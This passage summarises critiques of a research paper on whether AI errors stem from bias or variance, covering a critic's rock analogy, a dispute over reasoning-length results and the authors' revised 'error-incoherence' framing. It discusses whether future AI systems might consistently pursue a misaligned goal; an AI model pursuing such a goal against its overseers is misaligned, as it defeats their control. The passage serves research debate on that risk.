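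It has some bearing on the strong sense of goal-directedness, because a system that ends up somewhere different each time isn't steering towards one outcome. But consistent errors don't show that a system is steering. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has no variance in its answer, but only because it has learned a wrong fact.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM pointed out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias is almost always right, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance. He also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that the abstract emphasised the exceptions. In one exception, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that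 searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. The smallest networks were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias tells us little about capable systems that pursue the wrong goal.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. Harder questions take longer and produce more varied mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still less consistent. The critique replies that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, in which case the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

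In their reply to RobertM, the researchers agreed with some of his points and said that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. They said that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In the revised paper they use "error-incoherence", but they still predict in the abstract that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.
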